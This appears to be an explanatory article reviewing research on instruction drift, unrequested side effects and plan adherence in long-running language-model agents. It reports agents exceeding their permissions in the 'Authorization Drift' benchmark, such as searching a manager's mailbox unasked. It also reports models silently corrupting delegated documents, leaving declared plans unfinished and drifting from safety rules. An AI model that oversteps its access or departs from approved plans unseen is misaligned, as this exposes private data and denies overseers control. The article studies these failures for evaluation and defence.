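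The last figure overstates the drift because the model has one constraint to satisfy at first and three at the end. A model that obeyed each constraint 80% of the time throughout, independently of the others, would satisfy all its constraints 80% of the time at first and 51% at the end. Canaverde and colleagues also used a sliding window for conversations that outgrew a model's context, which may have removed the original instruction in some cases. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single constraint.

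When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its initial level, even late in the conversation, but then often fell faster. A model can therefore still follow a recent instruction in a long context, which is a good reason to repeat a plan.

*ContextEcho* (2026) found a different pattern in long coding sessions. Drift from the model's usual persona was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Text from sessions with one coding program, Claude Code, caused about twice as much drift as text from another, Codex CLI, so the kind of text in the context matters as well as its length. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, Claude Fable 5.1 drifted less, and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all, so drift isn't inevitable in a leading model.

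Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, GPT-5 mini kept perfectly to its goal only when the system prompt explicitly stated that it had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held.

A model may also break a constraint that it can still repeat. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) asks models to restate their constraints and counts a run as "knows but violates" if the restatement is at least 80% accurate but the proposal doesn't fully comply. An evaluator could also stop a model halfway through an article and ask which plan points remain. If the model lists them correctly but never covers them, giving it the plan again is less likely to help. This test is imperfect because the question itself may direct the model's attention back to the plan.

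### Unrequested changes

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured what else changes when a model rewrites a text on request. They gave each text a position in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each dimension runs from 0 to 1. Call the original text z₀, the requested position z* and the rewrite ẑ. The *steering error* is the distance from ẑ to z*, and it splits into two parts:

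- miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance from z₀ to z*
- orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction / distance from z₀ to ẑ

Miscalibration means that the requested change was too small or too large. Orthogonality measures side effects.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. A user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, but the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. The difficulty is 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3, and the text moved a straight-line distance of 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

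That is close to Llama 3.3 70B's median orthogonality of 0.718 in the full test. Its unrequested changes were about as large as its changes in the requested direction. Larger models generally came closer to the right amount of change but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. Llama 3.3 70B was also worse at making a text harder to read and less formal than at making it harder to read and more formal, probably because difficult texts tend to be formal.

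Reinforcement learning helped only partly. In a simpler test with two dimensions, it cut the mean steering error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects, measured as orthogonality, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model had fewer side effects partly because it copied the original text in 13% of cases, ignoring the request.

Another approach, *activation steering*, changes the model's hidden states directly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on two Gemma 2 models. Stronger steering generally brought more side effects. No activation method made the model express the requested concept more strongly than the best prompting method did without also doing more damage elsewhere. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) adds that a test can detect a side effect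 only in situations where the affected behaviour could appear, so a narrow test can make a method look harmless.

Small unrequested changes can also accumulate. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it back in date order. After ten pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Each edit ran in a new session, so the models weren't losing track of earlier instructions. Anyone who has a model repeatedly revise a long text to fit a plan should therefore compare the versions as well as recheck the plan points.

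### From outlines to safety rules

An agent told once, at the start of a long task, never to delete customer records might drift from that rule, just as models drift from outlines. Like an outline, the rule is text in the context, and files and tool results pile up after it. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that a chatbot that drifts from safety instructions becomes easier to *jailbreak*, or talk into giving harmful answers, although they didn't test such instructions. In McMillan's coding sessions and in SEQUOR, models also became less likely to follow standing rules, which are closer to a safety rule than an outline is.

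Other differences make the safety rule easier to follow than a plan. The rule often forbids something, and in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* models still followed prohibitions well. Following the rule also doesn't require the model to track its progress through a sequence.

Most importantly, developers can train a rule into the model so that it doesn't depend on one passage in the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models return to their default behaviour when they lose track of a user's constraints. If so, the effect of drift depends on that default. A model trained to refuse help with weapons should still refuse after losing track of a system prompt that tells it to. But a model may not have been trained to follow a company's own rule, such as asking a manager before any refund above $500, and could lose track of it as easily as it does an outline.

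*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents exceed their permissions when nobody is attacking them. Each of its 648 tasks offers both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email from a contact record also queries private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but exceeded its permissions in 57% of its runs. The most capable models did so in 43% to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without exceeding permissions.

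The agents mainly collected too much data early on, before a long context could have weakened their instructions, so most of this doesn't resemble drift from an outline, despite the name. Many of the limits were unstated professional norms, which the agents may never have treated as rules. Cao and colleagues also kept only tasks in which their two trial models overstepped in at least two of eight runs, so the rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The results do show that an agent can exceed its limits for reasons other than losing track of its instructions.

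Drift from outlines is a good reason to test safety rules late in long tasks, but developers can't use it to predict how often a particular rule will fail. A direct test would give the model the same opportunity to break a stated rule at step 5 in some runs and at step 200 in others. Repeating the rule just before step 200 in a third set of runs would show whether a reminder restores compliance.

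The acceptable failure rate also differs. A missed plan point may take an hour of rewriting to fix, while deleted records may be gone for good. If an agent had 200 chances to break a rule and an independent 99% chance of obeying it each time, it would complete only 13% of its runs without a violation. When a violation could do permanent damage, it is safer to have the software block the action.

### What approving a plan controls

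Some agents show the user a plan and wait for approval before they start. Approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry out the plan. Oota and colleagues found that agents often leave declared plans unfinished. An agent can also complete every step but take other actions in between. The program that Oota and colleagues used to check plans allowed these extra actions. That makes sense for measuring the order of steps, but the program would also pass an agent that searched a manager's mailbox without approval before drafting an email.

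Approval of a plan should therefore cover the agent's limits as well as its steps. Cao and colleagues describe an agent's permissions as the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long it may continue. Software can enforce the limits on data and tools by withholding access. Using separate components to plan and to carry out the plan wasn't a sufficient safeguard in their tests. Agents built this way overstepped less often, but they also completed far fewer tasks within their limits.

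The wording of the plan matters too. "Validate the patch" could mean running one test or rewriting the whole test suite, so someone who approves that line hasn't chosen between them.

### When the plan is wrong

A good argument against strict adherence is that people write plans before the work begins, when they know least about it. Oota and colleagues point out that an agent can fail by faithfully carrying out a plan that doesn't suit the task. Their models were also poor at choosing a type of plan. For every combination of model and benchmark, always using the best single type would have beaten letting the model choose. Forcing an agent to finish a bad plan makes it more predictable but no more useful. Similarly, if drafting chapter 12 of a novel reveals that the murderer has no plausible motive, the plan for chapter 20 should probably change.

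The usual reply is that an agent may depart from its plan if the departure is visible, so that whoever approved the plan can accept or reverse it. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 sometimes responded that it couldn't fit 4,000 required terms into a coherent report. Arize counted these responses as failures and found them frustrating, because a reader might have to read through a half-finished report to find the problem. Still, an open refusal is more useful than a polished report with half the terms missing, and it would be more useful again if it came at the top of the output.

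The software can make departures from the plan visible by requiring the agent to record which plan point it is changing, and why, before it acts. This record may leave out changes the agent didn't recognise as departures, so a separate program should also compare the actions with the plan wherever the steps are concrete enough. Using another model as the judge is riskier. Kutomanov cites a test with ten simultaneous instructions in which the score was 0.657 when a model judged the output and 0.213 when a program did.

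An agent that asks for approval of every small change defeats the purpose of delegating the work. It can just log a change that is easy to undo, such as reordering two tests, but it should wait for approval before it skips a backup or contacts a customer. An evaluator can then report the agent's plan adherence and the share of its departures from the plan that it logged.
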